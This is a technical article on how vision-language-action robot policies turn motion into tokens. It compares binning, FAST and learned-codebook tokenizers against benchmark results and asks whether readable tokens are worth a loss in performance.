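# Whether the performance cost of inspectable action tokenization in robot policies is worth paying

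## How robot policies turn motion into tokens

Inspectable action tokenization encodes a robot's movements as discrete symbols, or tokens, so that a person can tell from a single token, using at most a fixed table, which part of the motion it sets and to what value. The tokens come from a vision-language-action model (VLA), a neural network that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot actions. Other encodings represent a second of movement with far fewer tokens, each describing a pattern across many moments or joints. Shorter sequences make the network easier to train, but a person can learn little from any one of these tokens. Whether readable tokens are worth a lower success rate or slower movement depends on the size of the loss and on what people can do with the tokens.

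### From camera images to action chunks

*Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026) traces the term VLA to RT-2, a 2023 Google model. Its developers started with a vision-language model that had learned to answer questions about pictures from web images and text, then trained it further on a mixture of web data and recorded robot runs. The resulting model produced robot commands the same way it produced words. Robot datasets are several orders of magnitude smaller than the text and images on the internet, and this approach makes up for the shortage. A robot can use what the model learned from web data about objects the robot has never handled.

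In the survey's notation, a policy is a probability distribution π(A_t | o_t). The observation o_t contains the camera images, the instruction and the robot's joint readings at time t. The output A_t = [a_t, a_{t+1}, …, a_{t+H−1}] is an action chunk, a block of H consecutive actions that the network predicts at once. Each action is a short vector. For a single arm it often has seven entries: three for moving the gripper through space, three for turning it and one for opening or closing it. *FAST* (2025), in which the robotics company Physical Intelligence announced its own tokenizer, gives chunk lengths of three to five actions for crude systems and 20 to 50 for dexterous ones. Chunks keep successive movements consistent with each other. Because the network makes fewer separate decisions per task, they also limit compounding error, in which a small mistake leaves the arm somewhere slightly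 unfamiliar and makes the next prediction worse.

A language model cannot output such a vector directly. Its last layer assigns a probability to every entry in a finite vocabulary. The program picks one entry, appends it to the input and runs the network again to get the next. This process, called autoregressive decoding, takes longer the more tokens it generates. During training, an action tokenizer turns each recorded chunk into a token sequence, and the network learns to predict the next token as it does for text. When the robot runs, the tokenizer converts the predicted tokens back into numbers. *FAST* (Pertsch, Stachowicz and colleagues, 2025) follows earlier VLAs in overwriting the least used vocabulary entries with action tokens, so the network needs no new parts.

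### Three families of tokenizer

The simplest tokenizer, binning, divides the range of each action dimension into equal intervals, most commonly 256, and replaces each value with the number of its interval. If a dimension runs from −1 to 1, each interval is about 0.008 wide, and the value 0.3 falls in interval 166, counting from zero. *RT-1* (Brohan, Brown et al., 2022) used this scheme for a mobile robot at Google. *Transfer Learning in Robotics* (2023), a review, lists RT-1's 11 action variables: seven for the arm and gripper, three for the base, and one that switches between moving the arm, moving the base and ending the episode. RT-2 kept the intervals and wrote their numbers as text. *Open X-Embodiment* (2023), a project that pooled robot data from 21 institutions, gives "1 128 91 241 5 101 127" as an example of an action in this format. OpenVLA, an open model from 2024, also uses one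 token per dimension. Applied to a whole chunk, binning lists all the dimensions of the first step, then all those of the second, and so on, so a token's position alone identifies its dimension and time step.

FAST, the method of Pertsch and colleagues, compresses the chunk before it reaches the network. The tokenizer first rescales each dimension so that nearly all training values lie between −1 and 1. It then applies the discrete cosine transform, which expresses a curve as a weighted sum of cosine waves, from slow to fast. Smooth motion needs only a few of these waves. The tokenizer multiplies the weights by ten and rounds them to whole numbers, which turns most of them into zeros. It puts the numbers in one row, with the slowest waves of every dimension first. Finally, byte-pair encoding, a method that language models use for text, merges frequent combinations of numbers into single tokens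 from a vocabulary of 1,024. Physical Intelligence compares this to JPEG compression of images. Every step except the rounding is exactly reversible, but a single token no longer represents a single moment.

Learned codebooks replace the fixed cosine waves with patterns that a network finds in the data. In vector quantization, an encoder network compresses a chunk into a few vectors. The tokenizer replaces each vector with the closest entry in a learned list, called the codebook, and uses that entry's index as the token. A decoder network then turns the chosen entries back into a chunk. *ActionPiece* (Lian, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses a residual version, in which each codebook after the first encodes what the earlier ones missed. One vector s of the chunk becomes q_s = Σ_r e^(r)[z_s^(r)], a sum of one entry e from each of Q codebooks, where the indices z are the tokens. A chunk with S vectors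 therefore takes S × Q tokens. Their tokenizer uses 16 for eight steps of motion, where binning would need 56. A related method, finite scalar quantization, has no learned list and rounds each coordinate of the encoder's output to one of a few levels. Pertsch and colleagues object that such networks need careful tuning for each dataset. Lian and colleagues worry that compression can blur the small adjustments that separate one demonstration from another, in which case a policy that predicts every token correctly still executes the blurred version.

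The families differ greatly in how many tokens they need. One second of a seven-dimensional arm at 15 actions per second contains 7 × 15 = 105 numbers, so binning produces 105 tokens and the network must run 105 times. FAST averages 29 on the same data. Pertsch and colleagues counted both for one-second chunks from four datasets, at comparable reconstruction accuracy:

| Dataset | Dimensions | Actions per second | Tokens with binning | Tokens with FAST |
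|---|---|---|---|---|
| BridgeV2 | 7 | 5 | 35 | 20 |
| DROID | 7 | 15 | 105 | 29 |
| Table clearing | 7 | 20 | 140 | 28 |
| T-shirt folding, two arms | 14 | 50 | 700 | 53 |

The number of tokens from binning rises in proportion to the control rate, while FAST stays at roughly 30 tokens per arm or below. At five actions per second the difference is less than a factor of two, and the early binned models worked at such low rates. *ActionCodec2* (Dong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) averages 8.8 tokens per second for 15 Hz gripper motion on its own training corpus. Its scheme combines methods from different families, rounding each step separately, as binning does, and then merging symbols that occur together.

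Some VLAs generate actions without tokens. They attach a continuous head to the language model, which outputs real numbers either in one pass (regression) or by refining random noise into a chunk over several passes (diffusion and flow matching). This usually takes less time than decoding token by token. Kadam and Parsa call flow matching the current default in frontier systems. Many of these systems still use action tokens in training. For example, π0.5 learns from action tokens during pretraining and gets a flow-matching head later. Inspecting its action tokens would therefore show a training target rather than the commands sent to the motors, which come from the flow-matching head.

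### What LIBERO and DROID scores measure

Most comparisons between tokenizers use LIBERO, a simulated benchmark in which a Franka research arm handles household objects. It has 130 tasks, but VLA papers usually report four suites of ten, which vary the spatial layout, the objects, the goal and the length of the task. Each task has 50 demonstrations. The standard test runs 50 trials per task from fixed starting states, 2,000 in all, and the success rate is the share of trials that pass. Grachev, LaRocque and Moured (2026), in *How Much of Your VLA is kNN*, put the 95% margin of error on 2,000 trials at about 1.2 percentage points, so a one-point gap between two tokenizers may be chance.

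A LIBERO score shows that a policy can repeat tasks like those in its training data, but it reveals little about speed. In Dong and colleagues' standard runs, the simulator paused while the policy decoded, so the extra decoding time for long token sequences did not affect the score. Top scores are also close to the maximum. Kadam and Parsa list models at 97.1%, 97.9% and 98.6%, and some of the high scorers had no pretraining on robot data.

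Grachev and colleagues tested how well a robot could perform just by copying demonstrations. They stored about 137,000 moments from the LIBERO demonstrations. At every control step, their program finds the 13 stored moments most similar to the present one, taking at most one from each demonstration, and outputs a weighted average of the movements that followed them. This lookup succeeded in 91.7% of trials without any policy training, about the same as the 90.6% of π0-FAST, a VLA that uses the FAST tokenizer. A score in the low nineties on LIBERO therefore doesn't prove that a policy does more than recall demonstrations.

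Newer variants of the benchmark confirm that high LIBERO scores overstate robustness. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) alters the tasks in seven ways: object layout, camera viewpoint, the robot's starting pose, the wording of the instruction, lighting, background and image noise. OpenVLA-OFT, a descendant of OpenVLA with a continuous action head, succeeded 69.6% of the time across the resulting 10,030 tasks, down from 97.1% on the original ones. Its success rate was 93.3% with new backgrounds but only 31.9% with a changed starting pose. On the object suite, it did about as well with a blank instruction as with the original one. When the instruction named a different object in the scene, success dropped to nearly zero because the arm tended to carry out the original task.

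*LIBERO-PRO* (2025) reports a worse result: models that score above 90% on the original LIBERO benchmark fall to 0.0% after changes to objects, starting states, instructions and surroundings. Kadam and Parsa add that π0.5 held up better, keeping 38% on one suite. The gap between original and altered tasks has since narrowed. *ΔWAM* (2026), a model that predicts future observations along with actions, reaches 87.8% on LIBERO-Plus and 98.2% on LIBERO.

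These robustness figures reflect more than the choice of tokenizer. In tests by Fei and colleagues, OpenVLA, the best-known binned model, dropped from 76.5% to 15.6%. But it lacks a wrist camera, and they found that changes in viewpoint and lighting hurt models without one much more. They measured 61.6% for π0-FAST on LIBERO-Plus, while Grachev and colleagues measured 25.7% using a public checkpoint and a subset of 420 variants. The tokenization method was the same, so the difference must come from the trained weights or the choice of variants. Only a comparison that holds the backbone, data and cameras fixed can isolate the tokenizer's effect, and even then the ranking depends on the benchmark. In such a comparison by Lian and colleagues, a learned-codebook tokenizer named ActionCodec beat FAST on LIBERO by 93.7% to 92.1%, but the two scored about the same on LIBERO-Plus, at 64.2% and 64.3%.

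DROID is a dataset of demonstrations on real Franka arms, which a large consortium of researchers gathered over two years in university buildings and homes. In a demanding test, researchers train a policy on DROID and then run it on a real robot in a new room, with new objects and camera positions. Pertsch and colleagues ran 44 trials per policy over 16 tasks, such as wiping a table and putting a marker in a cup. They gave points for partial progress, such as one for picking up the right object and another for placing it correctly. Dong and colleagues likewise counted completed milestones, over 50 trials per policy. A score of 70% therefore does not mean that the robot finished 70% of its tasks, and it is not comparable with a LIBERO success rate.

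These tests include real contact and unfamiliar rooms, which LIBERO cannot offer, but their samples are small. If 44 trials were each scored pass or fail and half passed, the 95% margin of error would be about 15 percentage points. Each laboratory also chooses its own rooms and tasks. RoboArena, an evaluation network that Kadam and Parsa describe, reduces this problem by having seven institutions with the same DROID robot compare pairs of policies without knowing which is which. It has collected more than 600 such comparisons.

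Neither kind of score records what happened on the way to the goal. VLA-Arena, another simulated benchmark, reports a cumulative safety cost alongside the success rate. On its middle level of tasks with fixed obstacles, Lian and colleagues report almost the same success rate for Evo-Depth (66%) and Motus (67%), but safety costs of 8.7 and 72.0. Someone who wants readable tokens in order to catch dangerous movements may care about this difference, which the success rates don't show.

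The tokenizer fixes what the network learns to predict, so a developer has to choose it before training begins. If one tokenizer is easier to read and another performs better, the developer must decide which to use on which robots.

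## What a single token reveals about the motion

A developer choosing between tokenizers needs a more precise idea of what makes a token readable. Five properties matter, and the developer can test for each by changing one token, running the decoder again and comparing the two motions. A token is local in time if the change affects only one step, or a short known span of steps. It is local in dimension if only one joint, one direction or the gripper moves differently. Its meaning is independent of context if the same token in the same place always has the same effect, whatever the other tokens are. Its errors are bounded if a wrong token can spoil only a known part of the chunk. And a prefix is decodable if the tokens generated so far already yield usable actions. Only binning has all five:

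| Property | Binning | FAST | Learned codebook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local in time | Yes, one step | No, whole chunk | No, whole chunk or a fixed window |
| Local in dimension | Yes | Often not | No |
| Meaning independent of other tokens | Yes | No, depends on the lengths of earlier tokens | No, depends on all tokens decoded together |
| Bounded effect of a wrong token | Yes, one number | No, can garble or void the chunk | Only to the chunk or window |
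| Decodable prefixes | Yes, exact first steps | Not with the released decoder | Only with special training |

Different properties make tokens easy for a network to predict. In *OAT*, Liu, Han and colleagues (2026) judge tokenizers by three criteria: short sequences, a valid motion for every possible token sequence, and an order that runs from the coarse shape of the motion to its details. Binning meets only the second, because its sequences are long and its tokens are ordered only by step and dimension.

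### Limits of binned tokens

If a policy controls joints, even a binned token shows only how fast one joint, such as the elbow, turns at one moment, not where the gripper goes. Chan and Kao (2026), in *Steering Autoregressive Vision-Language-Action Policies via Action Token Intervention*, worked with a policy that outputs joint velocities for a Franka arm. To express "left" in its action space, they had to convert a direction in the room into joint velocities, using a matrix that depends on the arm's current pose. With binning, that movement would have taken seven tokens, none of which meant "left" by itself. A policy that outputs gripper displacements doesn't have this problem.

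Many policies output increments, and small rounding errors add up. ActionCodec2 (Dong et al.) gives an example in which the available movements are 10 mm apart and the arm should move 3.4 mm three times. Each movement is rounded separately to zero, so the arm ends up 10.2 mm behind even though every token is the closest one available. Real binned policies use much finer intervals, but errors add up in the same way for any tokenizer that rounds increments independently. FAST reproduces single actions from LIBERO to within 1 mm, but it still drifted about 40 mm per episode in ActionCodec2's replay test.

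Bounded error, as defined here, is a property of the decoder only, and a wrong token can also do harm outside it. Under autoregressive decoding, the token becomes part of the input for every later token, so the network may continue from the mistake. Pertsch and colleagues note that a binned policy trained on smooth, high-frequency motion can get a low training loss by copying the most recent action token. Such a policy would copy a wrong value too.

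### The FAST algorithm step by step

What a person can recover from a FAST token depends on the details of the five steps that produce it.

Normalization maps the 1st and 99th percentiles of each dimension's training data to −1 and 1. Pertsch and colleagues use percentiles rather than the minimum and maximum because large robot datasets contain occasional extreme values, which would squeeze ordinary motion into a narrow band. A person needs these percentiles to convert a normalized value back to millimetres or radians, but the percentiles are fixed for a given tokenizer setup and fit in a small table.

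Next comes the discrete cosine transform, which the tokenizer applies to each dimension separately. For a chunk with H steps, Chan and Kao write it as

Â(k,d) = Σ_t A(t,d) · cos(π/H · (t + ½) · k), with t from 0 to H − 1.

Here A(t,d) is the action in dimension d at step t, and Â(k,d) is the coefficient for wave number k. When k is 0, the cosine is always 1, so the coefficient is the sum of all the actions in that dimension. Higher values of k correspond to faster waves. A chunk with H steps gives H coefficients per dimension, so the representation is not yet any shorter.

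Then come scaling by ten and rounding, the only lossy step. A larger scale would keep more detail but leave fewer zeros to compress.

Flattening lists coefficient 0 of every dimension, then coefficient 1 of every dimension, and so on. Listing all the coefficients of one dimension before starting the next would instead keep neighbouring numbers within one dimension. Pertsch and colleagues chose to go coefficient by coefficient because policies ran more stably when they predicted the overall shape of the motion first.

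Finally, byte-pair encoding shortens the row by repeatedly merging the most frequent pair of neighbouring symbols into a new symbol, until the vocabulary is full. Long runs of zeros shrink to a few tokens, and each merged symbol always expands to the same sequence.

### A worked example

Take a gripper that stays at 0 for three steps and moves to 1 at the fourth: 0, 0, 0, 1. Compared with a gripper that never moves, binning changes one token, and a person can see from it when the gripper moved and how far. The cosine transform of the same signal is

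1, −0.92, 0.71, −0.38.

All four coefficients are nonzero, so no single one marks the event. Coefficient 0 gives the total movement but not its timing. Coefficient 1 is negative, which means the movement comes late in the chunk. A person has to combine all four to find out that all the movement happens in the last step.

Rounding errors spread in the same way. The released version of FAST uses the orthonormal form of the transform, which gives coefficients of 0.50, −0.65, 0.50 and −0.27. Multiplying by ten and rounding gives 5, −7, 5 and −3. These decode to −0.04, 0.01, −0.01 and 1.04, so the gripper gets tiny commands in the three steps where it should have stayed still.

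The inverse transform leads back from coefficients to actions:

A(t,d) = (1/H) · [Â(0,d) + 2 Σ_k Â(k,d) · cos(π/H · (t + ½) · k)], with k from 1 to H − 1.

The cosines depend only on the step, the wave number and the length of the chunk, so each action is a weighted sum of the coefficients with fixed weights. Because the inverse transform is linear, raising coefficient 1 by 1 shifts the four actions by about 0.46, 0.19, −0.19 and −0.46, whatever the other coefficients are.

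Because of this, a program can compute exactly how much each coefficient contributes to each action. For the gripper signal, using the unnormalized coefficients, the contributions are:

| Action | Coefficient 0 | Coefficient 1 | Coefficient 2 | Coefficient 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 0.25 | −0.43 | 0.25 | −0.07 | 0 |
| Step 2 | 0.25 | −0.18 | −0.25 | 0.18 | 0 |
| Step 3 | 0.25 | 0.18 | −0.25 | −0.18 | 0 |
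| Step 4 | 0.25 | 0.43 | 0.25 | 0.07 | 1 |

This account involves no estimates, but it isn't always helpful. In the first three steps, the table shows four nonzero contributions that cancel, so the gripper doesn't move. This is correct but of little use to someone asking why the gripper stayed still in step 2.

Coefficient 0 is easier to interpret than the others. Over a whole chunk, every wave except the constant one adds up to zero. If the actions are increments and the robot executes the full chunk, only coefficient 0 affects where a dimension ends up, and the rest affect how it gets there. A person could check each dimension's coefficient 0 against a limit on total displacement without decoding anything else. Checking a limit on peak speed would require all the coefficients.

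An error in one coefficient is also limited in size. With a scale of ten and a 15-step chunk (one second of DROID data), an error of one unit moves each action by at most about 0.04 in the range from −1 to 1, or about five binning intervals. It affects nearly every step, whereas a wrong bin token affects only one step but may be off by the full range.

### What byte-pair encoding adds

If FAST stopped after flattening, each token would stand for one coefficient of one dimension. A fixed table of cosines would be enough to read it, although the sequence would be as long as with binning. But byte-pair encoding then merges neighbouring numbers in the row, which belong to different dimensions, so a merged token often contains, say, the slow components of both the wrist's and the gripper's motion. It chooses which numbers to merge by how often they occur together, and *TOAST* (Shirai, Motoda and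 colleagues, 2026) notes that the resulting boundaries need not mean anything physically.

Tokens also differ in how many coefficients they contain. In Chan and Kao's setup, a chunk had ten steps and eight dimensions, or 80 coefficients. Their sequences ran from 8 to 36 tokens, including two that only marked the end. A token therefore held between about 2 and 13 coefficients on average, depending on the motion.

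Variable length makes the meaning of a token depend on those before it. *Ordered Action Tokens for Visuomotor Policy Learning* (2026) explains that the decoder expects a fixed number of coefficients and that each position in the row belongs to one frequency and one dimension. A small case shows what can go wrong. Let an arm move steadily at 0.2 per step while the gripper follows the signal above. The rounded arm coefficients are 4, 0, 0, 0 and those of the gripper are 5, −7, 5, −3. Suppose that the tokenizer groups the flattened row into four tokens: (4, 5), (0, −7, 0), (5, 0) and (−3). If the policy predicts a token for (0, −7) in place of the second one, every later number moves up one position:

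| | Arm 0 | Gripper 0 | Arm 1 | Gripper 1 | Arm 2 | Gripper 2 | Arm 3 | Gripper 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended | 4 | 5 | 0 | −7 | 0 | 5 | 0 | −3 |
| One number short | 4 | 5 | 0 | −7 | 5 | 0 | −3 | missing |

The gripper's 5 and −3 now belong to the arm. Liu and colleagues call this a spectral shift. They warn that padding or cutting the row to make it fit could make the robot move unpredictably, and they consider it safer to stop.

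When a row has the wrong length, the released decoder replaces the entire chunk with zeros, so one wrong token can erase a second of motion. Zero is the middle of each dimension's normalized range, so the robot doesn't necessarily stand still. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) write in *Real-Time Execution with Autoregressive Policies* that π0-FAST then outputs actions computed from the dataset's statistics.

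Lee and colleagues prevent such failures with constrained decoding. Before the robot runs, their program works out which coefficient counts the remaining tokens can still produce. During decoding, it blocks any token that would make the correct total unreachable, which guarantees a chunk of the right size within a fixed number of tokens. *Ordered Action Tokens for Visuomotor Policy Learning* objects that the constraint changes what the policy may sample.

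A row with the correct count can still have numbers in the wrong positions. In the example, suppose the policy also replaces the last token with one for (−3, 0). The row has eight numbers again, so it passes the length check, and constrained decoding would not catch the two errors either. The arm should have moved by a steady 0.2, but it now gets the commands 0.37, 0.15, −0.25 and 0.53, and the gripper drifts upward over the whole chunk instead of moving at the end. With binning, two wrong tokens would have changed only two of the eight numbers.

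Lee and colleagues found that the released code merges bytes rather than whole coefficients. It stores each coefficient as a text character, and characters outside the basic set of 128 take up more than one byte. A token can therefore end partway through a coefficient, and a person then needs the next token to read that coefficient.

Even so, a program can read a complete FAST sequence exactly. It expands the tokens from left to right, gives each coefficient its position, and applies the fixed cosine weights. Apart from coefficients split between two tokens, this assigns every token an exact share of every action. A table of the results would need an entry for every combination of token and starting position. With 1,024 tokens and the 105 coefficients of a DROID chunk, that is more than 100,000 entries, each listing effects on up to 15 steps in several dimensions. FAST tokens therefore do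 not qualify as inspectable tokenization, since a person cannot interpret one without first adding up the lengths of all those before it. An auditor with the decoder and a complete log, however, can recover everything the tokens encode.

Chan and Kao tested how much of a movement the first few tokens determine. They placed four blocks around a bowl and told the robot to put "the block" in it, without specifying which. They then encoded a one-second movement toward one block as FAST tokens, forced the policy to begin with the first few, and let it generate the rest. With one forced token, the robot chose the intended block in 38% of trials, not far above the 25% expected by chance. With two or four, it chose that block every time, and with six, in 94% of trials. The effect of one token is weak, probably because the direction of the movement is spread over the slow components of several joints,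 and a single token covers only some of them.

They also forced two tokens at later positions. The later the pair came, the less often the robot chose the intended block, although it still picked up a block and put it in the bowl. This fits the order of the coefficients, but the test measures more than decoding, because the policy received the forced tokens as input and could compensate for them with the tokens it generated afterwards.

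### Why learned decoders allow no exact account

With a learned codebook, a neural network replaces the cosine formula. *ActionCodec* (Dong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) writes the decoded chunk as Â = G(e_c1, …, e_cn), where each e is the codebook entry for one token and G is the decoder network, which takes all the entries together and outputs the whole chunk. In the residual codebooks of Lian and colleagues, the entries add up to a vector, and each entry's share of that vector is exact. But the vector has no physical units, and a nonlinear network turns it into motion.

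A single unit of such a network shows the difficulty. Many units add up their inputs and output the sum if it is positive, or zero if it is negative. If token A supplies 2 and token B supplies −1, the output is 1. Adding A first raises the output from 0 to 2, and adding B then lowers it to 1. Adding B first leaves the output at 0, and adding A then raises it to 1. A's share is therefore 2 or 1, depending on the order. Both calculations are correct, so any division of the output between the two tokens depends on a convention. The order makes no difference in the cosine formula.

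Transformer decoders add another source of dependence. OAT, a learned tokenizer, produces eight tokens for 32 steps, and its decoder uses attention, which weights each token by how it compares with the others. Changing one token can therefore change the influence of the other seven. Liu and colleagues also describe a version that builds the chunk from random noise, guided by the tokens, so the same eight tokens can decode to slightly different motions.

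Someone with access to the decoder can still replace a token, decode again and measure the exact difference, but the result is valid only for that combination of tokens. The VQ-VLA tokenizer, as Shirai and colleagues configured it, describes each window of five steps with four tokens, each from a list of 256. That allows about 4.3 billion combinations per window, too many to list. Each token does at least cover a known span of time, half a second at LIBERO's control rate. If a tokenizer used only one token per window, a person could decode each codebook entry once and catalogue the resulting motions.

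Design choices can also limit how far an error spreads. In an experiment with ActionCodec, Dong and colleagues replaced one predicted token during generation, let the policy continue, and measured the error in the decoded motion. The error stayed lower and more stable when the tokenizer computed each token without using information from the others than when it shared information between them. This makes the policy more robust to a wrong token, but it does not give the token a meaning a person could look up.

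OAT makes prefixes decodable by hiding a random number of tokens at the end of the sequence during training, so the decoder learns to build a full chunk from the tokens that remain. The first token then carries a rough version of all 32 steps, and later tokens refine it. On four tasks from the RoboCasa benchmark, policies succeeded in 47.7% of trials using only the first token and 54.6% using all eight. On LIBERO's long tasks, the figures were 11.7% and 56.3%. With binning, the first seven tokens of a seven-dimensional chunk fix the first action, whereas each further OAT token can still change every action in the chunk. A monitor that approved an OAT motion after one token would therefore have checked only a rough version of it.

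## The case for compressed tokens

Developers of compressed tokenizers judge a token by how much a network can learn from predicting it. Pertsch and colleagues set out this view in January 2025, when they introduced FAST, and their argument does not consider whether a person can read the tokens. They hold that binning works for slow, simple tasks but fails on tasks that need fast, precise movement, because most binned tokens then carry almost no new information. They propose compressing the motion before training, and they expect any sufficiently effective compression method to help.

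### Information per token

During training, the network's loss for each token is −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the correct token. If the earlier tokens make the correct token obvious, the network can get a small loss without using the images. Pertsch and colleagues therefore treat the learning signal from a token as proportional to its marginal information, which is the information it adds to the tokens before it.

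When motion is smooth, each new token adds less information as the control rate rises. If a joint value climbs steadily through all 256 intervals in one second, it moves about 51 intervals per step at 5 steps per second, so a network that repeats the previous value is far off at every step. At 50 steps per second, the same network is off by only about 5 intervals. At 800, the value stays in one interval for about three steps, so repeating it is correct about two times out of three. A network can therefore reach a low loss by copying the previous value, long before it has learned how the motion depends on the scene.

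The token counts for FAST allow a rough estimate of how little a binned token adds on real robot data. A FAST token comes from a vocabulary of 1,024, so it carries at most 10 bits. A shirt-folding chunk averages 53 such tokens, or at most 530 bits, and binning spreads the same motion over 700 tokens at comparable accuracy. The new information in successive tokens adds up to the information in the whole sequence. The average binned token therefore adds about 0.8 bits of useful information, although it has room for 8. The same calculation for all four datasets gives:

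| Dataset | Actions per second | Tokens, binning to FAST | Reduction | Useful bits per binned token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BridgeV2 | 5 | 35 to 20 | 1.75 times | 5.7 |
| DROID | 15 | 105 to 29 | 3.6 times | 2.8 |
| Table clearing | 20 | 140 to 28 | 5.0 times | 2.0 |
| T-shirt folding, two arms | 50 | 700 to 53 | 13.2 times | 0.8 |

These figures exclude any small jitter that binning records and FAST rounds away, so the true information per binned token may be higher.

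In their work on ActionCodec, Dong and colleagues put the argument in more general terms. They write the information available for predicting a token c_k as

I(c_k; V, L, c_<k) = I(c_k; V, L) + I(c_k; c_<k | V, L).

Here V stands for the images, L for the instruction and c_<k for the earlier tokens. The first term on the right is the information the images and instruction give about the token. The second, called residual grammar, is what the earlier tokens add to that. Splitting the same total in the opposite order, as I(c_k; c_<k) + I(c_k; V, L | c_<k), shows the copying problem directly. With densely sampled bins, the earlier tokens supply nearly all the information, and the images add almost nothing once the network has those tokens.

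*Ordered Action Tokens for Visuomotor Policy Learning* adds a reason based on token order. With binning, the first token the network predicts describes only one coordinate at one moment. In a coarse-to-fine code, the first token describes the whole movement, so the network has to infer from the images what the arm should do overall.

### The spline experiment

Pertsch and colleagues tested the argument on an artificial problem in which only the sampling rate changes. A small transformer received four random points and had to output the cubic spline, a smooth curve, that passes through them. They sampled each curve at between 25 and 800 steps and assigned every value to one of 256 intervals. The network predicted the curve well at low sampling rates, but its error rose steeply as the rate increased, until the network just repeated its first value. When the same kind of network predicted cosine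 coefficients instead, its error stayed low at every rate.

The four points determine the curve, so the task is equally hard at 25 steps and at 800. The experiment is therefore good evidence that dense binning can cause copying, but weaker evidence about robots. A one-second chunk has 20 steps in table clearing and 50 in shirt folding, at or below the low end of the tested range, where binning still did well. Unless a second of arm motion is much smoother than the test curves, the spline result alone doesn't predict that binning will fail on these tasks. Robot chunks also interleave 7 to 14 dimensions, which the toy problem leaves out.

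### Results on robots

For their main robot experiments, Pertsch and colleagues used the backbone of π0, a VLA built on a three-billion-parameter vision-language model. They changed only the tokenizer and kept the chunks at one second. In table clearing, one arm sorts twelve objects into a trash bin and a dish container, and the score is the share of objects placed correctly. The researchers deliberately made this harder by laying cutlery on top of trash and having objects block each other. In shirt folding, two arms fold a shirt that starts out flat, and a human rater decides whether the fold succeeded.

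Policies with binned tokens made no progress on either task, while policies with FAST learned both. A learned tokenizer based on finite scalar quantization also trained far better than binning, though FAST matched or beat it, especially on the dexterous tasks. A universal version of FAST, fitted to about a million chunks from many robots, did about as well as versions fitted to each dataset. Switching OpenVLA from binning to this universal version improved its shirt folding considerably, so the problem with binning is not specific to π0.

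Another test left out byte-pair encoding, so each token stood for one cosine coefficient and the sequences were as long as with binning. These policies did worse than those trained with full FAST but better than the binned ones, an advantage that sequence length cannot explain. Pertsch and colleagues attribute it to the cosine transform, which concentrates most of the information in a few tokens. They say the policies fell short of full FAST because, without byte-pair encoding, many repeated zeros remain, which dilute the learning signal and slow the robot down.

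This is better evidence that redundancy hurts real policies than the spline example is. It also bears on readability, because a person can read unmerged coefficients with a fixed table. Inspectable tokens can therefore provide part of FAST's benefit.

The team also trained a FAST policy on 75,000 successful DROID episodes, which took about four days on eight H100 GPUs. Without further training, the policy moved objects, opened cupboards and turned on taps at three university campuses, in rooms that were not in its training data. When it failed, it often still made a sensible attempt, such as reaching for the handle of a microwave door.

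Pertsch and colleagues describe this as the first successful test of a DROID policy in entirely new surroundings without fine-tuning. But earlier work on DROID had evaluated policies only after fine-tuning or training on additional data, so the lack of an earlier success doesn't show that a binned policy would have failed. OpenVLA supports their view better, because it used binning and learned well from the low-rate BridgeV2 and RT-1 data but fit DROID poorly. Pertsch and colleagues report complete failures of binning only on table clearing and shirt folding.

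### Training and running costs compared with diffusion

In the company's announcement, Pertsch and colleagues also say that FAST trains five times faster. This figure compares π0-FAST with the original π0, which uses flow matching rather than binning, so it doesn't measure how much performance a policy loses by using readable tokens.

π0-FAST and the flow-matching model learned from the same mixture of data, about 10,000 hours of robot motion. π0-FAST reached the same performance with a fifth of the GPU hours, including on folding laundry from a basket, and was clearly better when both models used the same amount of compute. On single tasks, the two performed about equally with less than 50 hours of demonstrations, but on the larger table-clearing dataset FAST needed a third as many training steps. On DROID, the flow-matching model often ignored the instruction, and FAST followed it more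 closely.

FAST loses much of this advantage when the robot runs. π0-FAST takes about 750 milliseconds to produce one second of motion on an RTX 4090 graphics card, while the flow-matching π0 takes about 100. π0-FAST is slower because it runs a network of two billion parameters once for each of 30 to 60 tokens, whereas π0 makes ten passes through an added network of 300 million. Pertsch and colleagues saw no harm to performance from the delay on their tasks, in which the objects stay still, but evaluations took much longer.

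Four months later, a team that included several of the same researchers wrote that slow decoding made π0-FAST worse at delicate and dynamic tasks (Driess, Springenberg and colleagues, 2025, *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models*). Their method uses FAST tokens in training but not at run time. The vision-language model learns to predict the tokens, while a smaller network learns to produce continuous actions from the larger model's internal state. The method prevents the smaller network's errors from changing the larger model during training, because an untrained action network can damage what the vision-language model already knows. In one of their examples, the original π0 was told to put a spoon in a bin and picked up a piece of trash instead.

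The case for using compressed tokens as a training aid still applies when a different network controls the robot. In that setup, readable tokens would not reveal that network's commands.

### Learned tokenizers

FAST uses a fixed formula, but the same reasoning applies to codes that a network learns. In *VQ-VLA*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues replaced OpenVLA's binning with a learned codebook. They trained the tokenizer on over 100 times more motion data than earlier tokenizers of its kind used, much of it from simulation.

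On LIBERO-90, a suite of 90 short simulated tasks, success rose from 73.5% to 81.0%, even though the tokenizer was not trained on LIBERO data. The choice of training data mattered a great deal. The 81.0% came from a tokenizer trained on two simulated datasets, and training on only the larger one gave 14.4%. On a real Franka arm, with a tokenizer trained on real and simulated data, average success on short tasks rose from 23% to 46%, and success at putting two cups in a basket rose from 15% to 50%. The robot also executed 11.8 actions per second, up from 4.2. With 20 trials per task, the result for any one task is uncertain, but the gains are large and in the same direction.

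These comparisons change two things at once, because the original OpenVLA predicts a single action at a time and VQ-VLA predicts five. Wang and colleagues therefore also trained OpenVLA to output five binned actions in a row:

| Policy | LIBERO-90 | Turning a pot upright | Putting a toy in a basket |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binning, one action | 74.8% | 30% | 20% |
| Binning, five actions | 66.5% | 10% | 0% |
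| Learned codebook, five actions | 86.6% | 60% | 45% |

With binning, predicting five actions was worse than predicting one. The actions in a chunk had nearly identical values and the arm moved slowly, so Wang and colleagues concluded that the policy was copying. The information argument predicts this behaviour, which occurred here in a real VLA with chunks of only 35 tokens. The choice of commands may have made it worse on the real robot, which received absolute gripper poses 20 times a second. At that rate, consecutive poses are close together even when the arm moves quickly. Displacement commands change more from step to step relative to their range.

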